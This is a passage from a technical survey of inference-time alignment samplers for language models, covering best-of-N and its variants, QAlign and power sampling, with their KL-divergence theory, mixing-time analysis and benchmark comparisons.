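where $F(y)$ is the probability that a base-model response scores at most $r(y)$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly less. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula for rewards without ties.

In the three-response example, $F$ is 0.70 for A, 0.99 for B and 1 for C. With $N=4$, best-of-$N$ returns A with probability $0.7^4=0.240$, B with probability $0.99^4-0.7^4=0.720$ and C with probability $1-0.99^4=0.039$.

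When rewards are continuous, $F$ and $F^-$ differ only infinitesimally and the formula becomes a derivative:

$$\pi_N(y)=\pi_0(y)\,N\,F(y)^{N-1}=N\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\big((N-1)\log F(y)\big).$$

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove this version, which has the same form as $\pi^*$ with $\log F$ in place of the reward and $1/(N-1)$ in place of $\beta$. Any rescaling of the rewards that keeps their order therefore leaves best-of-N unchanged. For example, best-of-4 returns C 3.9% of the time whether C's reward is 1.1 or 300, while C's probability under the target depends heavily on its reward.

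The two distributions coincide when $\log F$ is a linear function of the reward, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for rewards without ties, they coincide only then. The reward then has an upper bound $b$, and its distance below $b$ follows an exponential distribution. If that distance has mean $a$, then $F=\exp((r-b)/a)$, and best-of-N samples exactly from the target with $\beta=a/(N-1)$.

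Best-of-N can also match the target when rewards tie, which matters for mathematics and code. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ties are broken at random. Best-of-N and the target then both shift probability from incorrect answers to correct ones, while keeping the base model's relative probabilities within each group. If a tenth of the base model's answers are correct, best-of-4 returns a correct one with probability $1-0.9^4=0.344$, as does the target with $\beta=0.645$.

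### The KL formula is an upper bound

Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model as $\log N-(N-1)/N$. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower.

The interval picture explains both the formula and the inequality. The largest of $N$ uniform numbers has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and its KL from the uniform distribution is

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

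A user sees only which response's interval the number fell in. Merging outcomes like this cannot increase a KL divergence, and it reduces the divergence noticeably when single responses occupy long intervals. They do in the example, where the KL at $N=4$ is 0.453, compared with 0.636 from the formula.

The formula's error has no upper bound as $N$ grows. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N soon returns the better one almost every time, so the true KL levels off at $\log 2=0.693$, but the formula keeps growing and reaches 1.84 at $N=16$. If the highest-reward response has base probability $\varepsilon$, the formula exceeds the true KL by roughly $\log(N\varepsilon)-1$ once $N\varepsilon$ is large. In the three-response example at $N=1000$, the formula gives 5.91 and the true KL is 4.60.

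In the other direction, the gap is at most $2N(N-1)$ times the probability that two base-model draws are identical. That probability is negligible for an essay of several hundred words, so the formula is accurate at any practical $N$. It can be less accurate for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as one asking for the capital of France, and the formula was already loose at $N$ of about 20.

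They propose an estimator that needs only the base probability $\varepsilon$ of the response that best-of-N returned:

$$d_N(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^N\Big(\log N+(N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{N-1}{N}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is the exact KL for a model whose best response has probability $\varepsilon$ and whose other responses are all vanishingly rare. The first term comes from those other responses and the second from the best one. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. In the example at $N=4$, it averages 0.538, about halfway between the true value and the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true KL. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. A single estimate can be far off when the returned responses differ widely in base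 probability.

Published charts that plot best-of-N's reward against the old formula place it too far to the right, so its real trade-off is at least as good as it appears there.

### Win rate

Researchers often measure alignment by win rate, the probability that a response from the new distribution scores higher than an independent response from the base model, with ties counting half. For best-of-N, this comparison involves $N+1$ independent base-model responses, the $N$ that best-of-N chooses from and the one it is compared against. Without ties, each is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. Identical responses produce ties, which can lower the win rate, and Beirami and colleagues prove that $N/(N+1)$ is an upper bound in general. In the example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 73.2%, against a bound of 80%.

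Win rate is the average rank of a response, so a method that tilts by rank should do well on it. Best-of-4 does, but its expected reward is less impressive:

| | Expected reward | KL from the base model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.839 | 0.453 | 0.732 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.823 | 0.299 | 0.658 |
| Target, β = 0.868 | 0.966 | 0.453 | 0.690 |

At a KL of 0.453, the target has an expected reward of 0.966, while best-of-4 has only 0.839 because most of its divergence comes from moving probability from A to B. It multiplies B's probability by 2.5 and C's by 3.9, although C's reward is three times B's. Best-of-4 has the higher win rate, however. No distribution with this KL has a win rate above 0.732, to three decimals, so best-of-4 is practically optimal by that measure.

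When individual responses are very rare, a win rate of 0.8 requires a KL of at least 0.617, and best-of-4 reaches it at 0.636. Beirami and colleagues plot the best-of-N and optimal curves and find similarly small differences. A chart of win rate against KL can therefore make best-of-N look nearly optimal even where a sampler closer to $\pi^*$ would earn more reward.

An alternative to best-of-N is to draw responses until one passes a fixed score. If a fraction $w$ of base-model responses pass, this method has a win rate of $1-w/2$ and a KL divergence from the base model of $\log(1/w)$. Winning 80% of the time requires $w=0.4$, which gives an average of 2.5 draws and a KL of 0.916. At the same win rate, the threshold method needs fewer draws than best-of-N, but best-of-N stays closer to the base model.

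### Long responses

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N approaches the reward-tilted distribution as responses grow longer. They assume that the model draws each token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For a response of $L$ tokens, they set $N=e^{L\delta}$ and compare best-of-N with the reward-tilted distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is $L\delta$.

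The argument starts from the probability that a base-model response averages a reward of $s$ per token. This probability shrinks like $e^{-LJ(s)}$, where $J(s)$ is the smallest KL per token at which any distribution attains that average. The best of $e^{L\delta}$ draws therefore averages close to the $s$ at which $J(s)=\delta$, which is also the target's average. Best-of-N's KL from the base model is at most $\log N=L\delta$, which is the target's KL. Any distribution that stays within that KL and falls short of the target's reward by $x$ has a KL of at most $x/\beta$ from the target. Yang and colleagues conclude that the KL between best-of-N and the target, divided by $L$, goes to zero.

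Dividing the KL by $L$ makes the result much weaker. Suppose each token's reward is normally distributed. The total reward of a response from the target then has a standard deviation that grows with $\sqrt L$, while the highest total among exponentially many draws varies by an amount that hardly depends on $L$. Best-of-N is therefore much more concentrated than the target, and the KL between the two distributions over whole responses grows like $\tfrac12\log L$. The theorem still holds because $\log L/L$ goes to zero.

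The required $N$ is also too large for most uses. At a KL of 0.1 per token, a 200-token response needs about 485 million ($e^{20}$) draws.

Yang and colleagues report much closer agreement than the theorem guarantees. With randomly generated models and rewards over more than 1,000 possible responses, the KL between best-of-N and the target stayed below 0.01 for every $N$ up to 1,000. This may be because they define the reward as the logarithm of a probability. The logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the exponential shape for which best-of-N and the target coincide, so if they generated the probabilities from uniform random numbers, the test was close to the most favourable case.

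Real language models choose each token based on the earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one, with rewards summed over pairs of neighbouring states. The same per-token conclusion holds, again with $N=e^{L\delta}$. Their proof replaces the tilted token distribution with a tilted transition matrix, whose largest eigenvalue determines the normalising constant for long sequences.

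A language model with a fixed context window is formally a Markov chain if the state is the whole window. But the theorem describes the chain's long-run behaviour, and there are so many states that a response ends long before the chain settles into it. The extension does show that the result doesn't require tokens to be independent, but we can infer little from it about how close best-of-N with 16 or 64 draws comes to $\pi^*$ on actual text.

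### Soft best-of-N

A small change makes the procedure converge to the target for any bounded reward. Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, draw $N$ responses as before, but then choose among them at random, picking $y_i$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(r(y_i)/\beta)}{\sum_{j=1}^N\exp(r(y_j)/\beta)}.$$

As $\beta$ goes to zero, the softened version becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as $\beta$ grows, it becomes a single draw from the base model. At any fixed $\beta$, the average of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ over the $N$ draws estimates $Z$, so when $N$ is large, the probability of returning $y$ is close to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) gives a short proof that the limit as $N$ grows is exactly the optimum of the KL-regularised objective.

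Verdun and colleagues bound the error at finite $N$. Write $\pi_{N,\beta}$ for the distribution of the response that soft best-of-N returns. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{N,\beta})\le\log\!\left(1+\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(e^{r/\beta})}{Z^2}\right)=\log\!\left(1+\frac{C_{\mathrm{avg}}-1}{N}\right).$$

The fraction inside the first logarithm is the squared coefficient of variation of $e^{r/\beta}$, which equals average coverage minus one. The number of draws must therefore grow in proportion to average coverage. In the example at $\beta=1$, where average coverage is 2.41, 141 draws are enough to guarantee a KL of at most 0.01. At $\beta=0.5$, where average coverage is 34.8, the same guarantee takes about 3,400 draws.

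For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues give a simpler bound of $\sinh^2(1/2\beta)/N$. This is $0.27/N$ at $\beta=1$ but about $5{,}500/N$ at $\beta=0.1$, so the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

This KL is from the target to the sampler, while the shortfall in the regularised objective is $\beta$ times the KL from the sampler to the target. Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of the KL, so the theorem still bounds the total variation distance and therefore the loss of expected reward. The sampler returns one of $N$ base-model draws, so its KL from the base model is at most $\log N$.

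Verdun and colleagues also bound the loss of reward directly. If rewards are non-negative, the expected reward falls short of the target's by at most a fraction $M/(M+N)$, where $M = e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z - 1$ and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If some response attains $r_{\max}$, then $M$ is the worst-case coverage minus one.

Soft best-of-4 at $\beta=1$ returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.526, 0.441 and 0.032. Its KL from the target is 0.082, well below the bound of 0.302. Its expected reward is 0.538, 35% below the target's 0.823, while the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 73%. Four draws seldom include C, so the sampler can't match the target's probability of 0.119 for C.

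The resulting distribution is still efficient. Its KL from the base model is only 0.073, and no distribution with that KL has an expected reward above 0.545. With few draws, soft best-of-N behaves much like the target at a larger $\beta$. Verdun and colleagues plot a similar case with three responses, where soft best-of-N stays near the best possible trade-off for every $N$, while ordinary best-of-N comes close only at around 50 draws.

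In the paper's two-outcome example, the KL falls faster than $1/N$, although the paper offers the example as proof that the $1/N$ rate cannot be improved. With equally likely outcomes, rewards of 0 and 1, and $\beta=1$, the KL is 0.111 for one draw, 0.030 for two and 0.0066 for four, so each doubling of $N$ divides it by roughly four. This is expected because each response's probability is off by an amount proportional to $1/N$, and the KL between two similar distributions depends on the square of their difference. The upper bound is still correct, but for large $N$ it overstates the number of draws needed.

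The rejection sampler from the Bayesian reading gives exact samples and takes 11.9 draws on average in the three-response example at $\beta=1$. However, it requires the maximum reward in advance, whereas soft best-of-N needs only the scores of its own candidates. The number of draws rejection sampling will take for a particular prompt is also unknown beforehand.

### Whole responses and blocks

Both versions choose among complete responses, which becomes wasteful as responses get longer. Verdun and colleagues study this in a simple model, where a response consists of $L$ independent symbols and its reward is the average of the symbols' rewards, each between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a random response beats the expected reward by at least $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2L\epsilon^2}$. The number of draws best-of-N needs for any fixed gain therefore grows exponentially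 with length.

If a response has 200 symbols, each good with probability one half, finding one with 75% good symbols takes at least $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, draws of complete responses on average. Drawing each symbol twice and keeping the better one gives 75% good symbols on average, using 400 symbol draws in total.

Softening the choice doesn't remove this problem. Average coverage still multiplies from symbol to symbol, as it did with the forbidden letter, so it grows exponentially with length if the strength of the tilt per symbol is fixed. Verdun and colleagues state a separate bound for blocks of symbols, but it is wrong as printed. For a block of four fair coin flips at $\beta=1$ and $N=1$, the bound is below 0.0001, but the true KL is 0.031. Applying their main theorem to the whole block gives a valid bound and leads to the same exponential growth.

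Symbol-by-symbol selection works so well here because the reward of each symbol is known as soon as it appears and has no effect on later ones. Verdun and colleagues acknowledge that text has neither property, and note that calling a reward model at every token may take more computation than it saves. A compromise is to choose among blocks of several tokens. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise best-of-N generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with an $N$ about ten times smaller. To aim for $\pi^*$, however, each block's score would have to reflect the look-ahead value.

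### A random number of draws

Like best-of-$N$ sampling, Best-of-Poisson returns the highest-scoring response, but it draws $N$ from a Poisson distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes it as a close approximation to the tilted distribution when rewards are uniformly distributed.

If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and $N$ is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $1/\beta$ and redrawn whenever it is zero, the highest of the $N$ rewards follows the target distribution exactly. Given $N$, the highest reward is below $t$ with probability $t^N$. Averaging $t^N$ over the Poisson distribution gives $e^{-(1-t)/\beta}$, so the highest reward has a density proportional to $e^{t/\beta}$, which is the target. At $\beta=0.1$ this takes about 10 draws on average, the same as rejection sampling, but the number of draws is set before any of them are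 scored.

Real reward scores are rarely uniform, but their ranks are uniform if the scores are continuous. Since the highest score also has the highest rank, best-of-Poisson always samples exactly from the base model tilted by $\exp(F/\beta)$. That distribution has the highest win rate possible at its KL. For a win rate of 0.8, the KL is the 0.617 mentioned above. How well the distribution approximates $\pi^*$ itself, though, depends on how close the reward scores are to uniform.

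### Drafting with a smaller model

The other way to save is to make each draw cheaper. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) take candidates from a small draft model $\pi_S$ and correct for the difference. The target can be written as a tilt of the draft model:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_S(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[r(y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_S(y)}\Big]\right).$$

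Soft best-of-N on draft-model samples, with the bracketed term as the reward, therefore approximates the same $\pi^*$. The base model only computes the probability of existing text, which takes one parallel pass instead of one pass per token.

Geuter and colleagues apply this to one reasoning step at a time, using a reward model for partial solutions to score each candidate step. If the chosen step's corrected reward falls below a threshold, the system discards the drafts and runs soft best-of-N with the base model for that step.

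The guarantee assumes that the ratio $\pi_0/\pi_S$ is bounded, so that the draft model can produce everything the base model can. For rewards up to $R$, the KL from the target to the sampler is then at most $\epsilon$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\big(\chi^2(\pi_0\|\pi_S)+1\big)e^{2R/\beta}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}.$$

The first theorem covers a single reasoning step and leaves out the fallback to the base model. A second theorem includes the fallback and shows that, under a further mild assumption, the expected true reward approaches that of the target distribution at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$.

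The first bound does not cover the experiments, which use $\beta=0.05$ and rewards up to 1, so that $e^{2R/\beta}=e^{40}$. Even with a lax $\epsilon$ of 1, the bound applies only with more than $10^{17}$ samples per step, and Geuter and colleagues used at most 256. The bound is a sufficient condition and may be very pessimistic, but it cannot explain the measured results.

In experiments on five sets of mathematics and science questions, Qwen models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters drafted for models of 7 and 14 billion. The method was more accurate than soft best-of-N with the draft model alone and approached the accuracy of soft best-of-N with the large model. It reduced total running time by up to 28% compared with the large model. With 16 candidates and the 14-billion-parameter model, it produced 51% more reasoning steps per second while losing about 3% in relative performance. The first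 theorem covers the method without the fallback. That version did clearly worse when $N$ was small, but the difference narrowed as $N$ grew.

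## Markov chains over whole responses: QAlign and power sampling

Best-of-N draws each response from scratch, even if the previous one was good. We can instead keep one response and revise it repeatedly. The successive versions form a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. With the right rule for accepting revisions, the current response is approximately a sample from $\pi^*$ after enough steps. The rule doesn't require look-ahead values or the normalising constant.

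### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Suppose we have some way of proposing a new response $y'$ when the current one is $y$, and let $q(y'\mid y)$ be the probability of that proposal. If the chain accepted every proposal, it would settle into a distribution that depends on $q$ alone. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and which Hastings generalised in 1970, corrects for this by accepting the proposal with probability

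$$a(y\to y')=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\pi^*(y')\,q(y\mid y')}{\pi^*(y)\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\}.$$

If the chain rejects the proposal, it stays at $y$, and $y$ counts again as the next state.

To see why this works, suppose the current response already follows $\pi^*$. The probability that it is $y$ and that the chain then moves to $y'$ is

$$\pi^*(y)\,q(y'\mid y)\,a(y\to y')=\min\{\pi^*(y)\,q(y'\mid y),\ \pi^*(y')\,q(y\mid y')\}.$$

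Swapping $y$ and $y'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the chain moves from $y$ to $y'$ as often as it moves back. This property, called detailed balance, means that a chain that has reached $\pi^*$ stays there. If the chain can also reach any response from any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, its distribution converges to $\pi^*$ from every starting point.

### Cutting and regenerating

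QAlign, introduced in *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), applies the rule to language models. The chain starts with one response from the base model. At each step it picks a position $i$ uniformly among the current response's tokens, keeps everything before $i$, and samples a new ending from the base model. This move comes from QUEST, an earlier sampler for machine translation.

Write $|y|$ for the length of $y$, $x$ for the part that the step keeps, and $s$ and $s'$ for the old and new endings. Then

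$$\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,\pi_0(s'\mid x)}{\pi_0(x)\,\pi_0(s\mid x)}\,e^{(r(y')-r(y))/\beta},\qquad \frac{q(y\mid y')}{q(y'\mid y)}=\frac{\pi_0(s\mid x)/|y'|}{\pi_0(s'\mid x)/|y|}.$$

In the first ratio $Z$ and the probability of the kept text cancel. Multiplying the two ratios then cancels the probabilities of the endings, because the base model wrote the new ending with the same probability that the target assigns to it before the tilt. What remains is

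$$a(y\to y')=\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y')-r(y)}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}.$$

The algorithm therefore needs only text, rewards and lengths. It does not use the model's token probabilities or the logits from which the model computes them, so it can run on a closed model through any interface that continues a given text.

The length ratio corrects for the fact that a shorter response has fewer places to cut, so each place is more likely to be chosen. Without this factor, the chain would still converge, but to a distribution proportional to $|y|\,\pi^*(y)$. A response twice as long as another would then get twice the weight it should, relative to the shorter one.

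In the three-response example, every response has two tokens, so the length ratio is always 1. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the current response is B, which begins with token $t$. Half the time, the chain cuts at the first token and draws a whole new response, which is C with probability 0.01. The other half, it cuts at the second token, keeps $t$, and draws C with probability $1/30$. So it proposes C with probability 0.0217, and always accepts because the reward rises from 1 to 3. It proposes A with probability 0.35 and accepts with probability $e^{-1}=0.368$, so it moves to A with probability 0.129. Otherwise it stays at B, with probability 0.850.

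The return move from C to B has probability $0.628\times e^{-2}=0.085$. Multiplying each move's probability by the target probability of its starting point gives $0.467\times0.0217=0.0101$ from B to C and $0.119\times0.085=0.0101$ from C to B, as detailed balance requires.

### How many steps it takes

Convergence in the limit does not determine how many steps the chain needs to get close to the target. If the chain in the example starts from a base-model draw, the probability of C is 0.01 at first, 0.081 after ten steps and 0.110 after 22, when the total variation distance from the target first falls below 0.01. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to come within a given distance of the target from any starting response.

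Faria and Smith prove no bound on it, but a crude one follows from their acceptance rule. At every step, the chain cuts at the first token with probability $1/|y|$ and then proposes a fresh draw from the base model. If no response is longer than $L$ tokens, multiplying the probability of that proposal by the probability of accepting it gives

$$P(y\to y')\ \ge\ \frac{\pi^*(y')}{L\,C_{\max}},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is worst-case coverage. Each step thus has at least a $1/(L\,C_{\max})$ chance of behaving like an exact draw from $\pi^*$, whatever the current response is. After $n$ steps, the total variation distance is at most $(1-1/(L\,C_{\max}))^n$, so $L\,C_{\max}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps are enough to bring it below $\varepsilon$. In the example, this gives 110 steps for a distance of 0.01, five times the actual number. Rejection sampling needs only $C_{\max}$ draws on average, so this argument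 gives the chain a guarantee that is worse by a factor of at least $L$.

The chain can actually be slower than independent sampling by a factor of $L$. Suppose all responses have 200 tokens, and the current one opens with a token that the base model picks 99% of the time, while nearly all the good responses open differently. To reach them, the chain must cut at the first token, which has probability 1/200, and the base model must then choose another opening, which has probability 1/100. This takes at least 20,000 steps on average, and a run of 4,096 steps has at most a 20% chance of doing so. Independent sampling would produce another opening in one of every 100 responses on average.

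In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove a lower bound of this kind for a tree of possible reasoning paths, where most tokens follow automatically from earlier ones and only a few are real decisions. If the earliest decision comes at token $b$ of a text with $T$ tokens, a chain that chooses its cut point uniformly at random needs at least on the order of $T/b$ steps. They deliberately keep the model simple by assuming that the target is nearly uniform over the paths, that the subtrees below each decision have the same shape, and that the proposals match the target closely after every prefix.

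That last assumption leaves out another cause of slow mixing. Once the chain has improved the later text, it rarely accepts a proposal that regenerates everything after an early cut. Suppose again that a response has 200 independent symbols, each good with probability one half under the base model, and that the tilt triples the weight for every good symbol. Typical responses from the target have about 150 good symbols, whereas regenerating everything gives about 100. The average probability of accepting such a replacement is at most $2^{200}/3^{150}$, or about 4 in a trillion, so the chain would keep revising the ending while the opening stayed the same.

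### QAlign on grade-school mathematics

Faria and Smith tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on GSM-Symbolic, which varies the numbers in such problems and adds redundant clauses. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the reward model from the same Llama model, on 64 pairs of that model's answers per problem, chosen using the correct answers. Each method generated 4,096 solutions per problem.

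QAlign returns the answer that occurs most often along the chain. For tasks without a definite answer, it returns the response that is most similar on average to the others, measured by word overlap. This rule is called minimum Bayes risk, and majority voting is the special case where two responses count as similar only if their answers match. Either way, the result is not a draw from $\pi^*$. Voting can turn a 40% chance of the correct answer into near certainty if the wrong answers are scattered, so the accuracy figures measure sampling and voting together.

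On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as computation increased. Majority voting over ordinary base-model samples improved at first and then levelled off. Best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while, but its error rate began to rise before it reached 4,096 samples. Weighted voting, which counts each base-model sample in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$, did well at first but fell behind beyond about $9\times10^{14}$ floating-point operations. Faria and Smith report a relative gain in accuracy over a single response of 35% on GSM8K and 98% on GSM-Symbolic.

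We can learn little about the reward model from the second figure, however. Best-of-N and weighted voting both performed poorly on GSM-Symbolic, probably because the reward model had learned patterns specific to GSM8K. Plain voting, which ignores the reward model, did better, and QAlign, given enough computation, only matched it. This is still evidence that QAlign is less affected by a poor reward model than best-of-N and weighted voting are.

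The choice of $\beta$ helps explain this tolerance. Faria and Smith set $\beta=1$ because the chain then accepted about half its proposals on 128 training samples. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and every step regenerated the whole response, 50% acceptance would imply $\beta\approx1.05\sigma$ and a KL from the base model of about 0.46, roughly that of best-of-3. Steps that regenerate only part of the response keep the old and new rewards correlated, so the actual tilt can be stronger. But the tilt stays fixed as the chain runs, whereas best-of-N favors high rewards more strongly with every extra sample. By Faria and Smith's approximation for normal rewards, best-of-4,096 corresponds to $\beta\approx0.28\sigma$.

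The high acceptance rate does not ensure good mixing, although they also say it does. A proposal that cuts the response near its end changes little, so the chain accepts it easily. A chain can therefore accept half its proposals and still never change the opening of the response.

Another experiment used a general-purpose reward model with Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following. With 1,024 samples per question, QAlign averaged 67.1%, plain voting 62.3%, weighted voting 59.2% and best-of-N 53.5%. QAlign also scored slightly higher than voting with a fine-tuned version of the model. Weighted voting and QAlign approximate the same vote under $\pi^*$, so with the same $\beta$ they would give the same answers in the limit. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, weighted voting scored 53.0% and QAlign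 58.0%, so at least one of them was still some way from that limit. Faria and Smith attribute the gap to weighted voting, which can't steer its samples towards high rewards, but the results don't rule out that QAlign's chain was also far from $\pi^*$ and that its errors happened to raise its score.

The chain's steps also have to run one after another, so the method is slower than best-of-N on hardware that can generate many responses at once. But each step regenerates only half a response on average.

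### Power sampling: likelihood as the reward

The same kind of chain can work without a reward model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples from the power distribution, which is proportional to $\pi_0(y)^\alpha$ with $\alpha>1$. This is the reward-tilted distribution for the reward $r(y)=\log\pi_0(y)$, with $\alpha=1+1/\beta$. It makes likely responses more likely, which helps only if those responses are also good. In the three-response example, the most likely response, A, is the worst. At $\alpha=2$, the power distribution raises A's probability from 0.70 to 0.85 and nearly eliminates C.

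Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, which raises the probability of each next token to the power $\alpha$ and renormalises at every step. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token responses. Rescaled to sum to one, the base model's probabilities are 0.444 for *ab* and 0.278 each for *ba* and *bb*.

| | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
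| Low temperature, α = 2 | 0.390 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.561 | 0.219 | 0.219 |

Low-temperature sampling favours *b* as the first token because its total probability is 0.556, which makes the likeliest response less likely than it is under $\pi_0$. The power distribution also reflects how likely the full responses are, and *b* leads to two moderately likely ones while *a* leads to a single likelier one. The two methods differ by a look-ahead value, the sum of $\pi_0(\text{continuation}\mid\text{prefix})^\alpha$ over all continuations, which is 1 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*.

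Karan and Du build the response in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a maximum of 3,072. After adding each block, they run ten Metropolis–Hastings steps on the text so far. Each step cuts the text at a uniformly random position and regenerates the rest, up to the end of the current block. Early text therefore gets revised while there is little later text to discard. They use $\alpha=4$, and for the main reasoning tests they draw proposals from the base model at temperature $1/4$. Since these proposals don't follow $\pi_0$, the probabilities don't cancel in the acceptance ratio as they do in QAlign, so the method needs access to them.

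The power sampling paper estimates that its method takes 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation for an average MATH500 response of 679 tokens. The paper's formula approximates a sum over blocks and gives too low a figure for responses this short. Adding up the four blocks gives about 13.5 times, and the multiple rises to about 42 for a response of 3,072 tokens.

### Results against reinforcement learning

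The comparison is with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Karan and Du applied it to training problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. HumanEval consists of 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in science. The figures are percentages correct with one response per question:

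| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | |
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | | | |
| Base model | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

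With Qwen, power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics and outperforms it on programming, which the GRPO model was not trained on. The largest reported advantage over GRPO is 59.8 points, on HumanEval with Phi, but much of this gap is because GRPO training made Phi worse at programming. Low-temperature sampling alone accounts for a large part of the improvement over the base model, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen gains on MATH500.

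Power sampling differs most clearly from GRPO when one draws several responses to each question and counts the question as solved if any of them is correct. GRPO's advantage over the base model fades as the number of responses grows. Power sampling stays ahead of GRPO and eventually matches the base model, so it seems to keep the variety that GRPO lost.

### Faster and corrected chains

Zhou and colleagues keep the target but choose better places to cut. Their method, Entropy-Cut, computes the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution at every position and favors cuts where the entropy has just jumped, since a jump may mark a real decision. To check this, they regenerated endings from positions with large and small jumps, and found that the fraction of distinct final answers was 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after small ones. In their tree model, the mixing time with Entropy-Cut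 grows with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens.

Entropy-Cut scored higher than uniform cuts in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks when both used ten steps per block. The gain varied greatly. On MATH500 it was 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (from 73.1% to 79.0%) but only 0.1 for Phi-4-mini. Other 2026 samplers for the power distribution generate tokens in order instead of running a Markov chain. They either maintain a population of partial responses or estimate the look-ahead values from trial continuations. In Zhou and colleagues' own implementations, both kinds usually scored within a few points of Entropy-Cut.

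Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, found a more basic problem. When a response ends early, Karan and Du's implementation regenerates only up to its current length, so a revision can shorten the response but never lengthen it. The correct acceptance rule would reject every such shortening because the reverse move has probability zero, but the implementation can accept them. The chain is therefore not guaranteed to converge to the power distribution. In a two-token example by Theodoropoulos and colleagues, its total variation distance from the target settles at 0.5. Letting every revision run up to a fixed maximum length solves the problem.

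They combine this correction with parallel tempering, which runs several chains with different values of $\alpha$. Chains with a small $\alpha$ move easily between lines of reasoning, and neighbouring chains sometimes swap their responses. For powers $\alpha_1<\alpha_2$ and current responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability of accepting a swap is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\big[(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)(\log\pi_0(y_1)-\log\pi_0(y_2))\big]\right\}.$$

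The two chains therefore always swap responses when the one with the smaller power has the likelier response. A swap needs no further model computation, because the chains have already stored both likelihoods.

With Qwen3-8B, parallel tempering scored 88.0% on MATH500 and 58.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A single chain that generated the same number of tokens scored 85.6% and 54.9%. Parallel tempering also beat the same number of chains run without swaps. Running four chains took about 3.7 times the peak memory for stored context. Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that the original power sampler did worse than ordinary sampling on most of the benchmarks they tried with the newer Qwen3.5-9B.

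### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the gains come from searching for likely text rather than from the power distribution, because the samplers are too far from convergence at practical budgets. The paper covers both the Metropolis–Hastings sampler and its successors.

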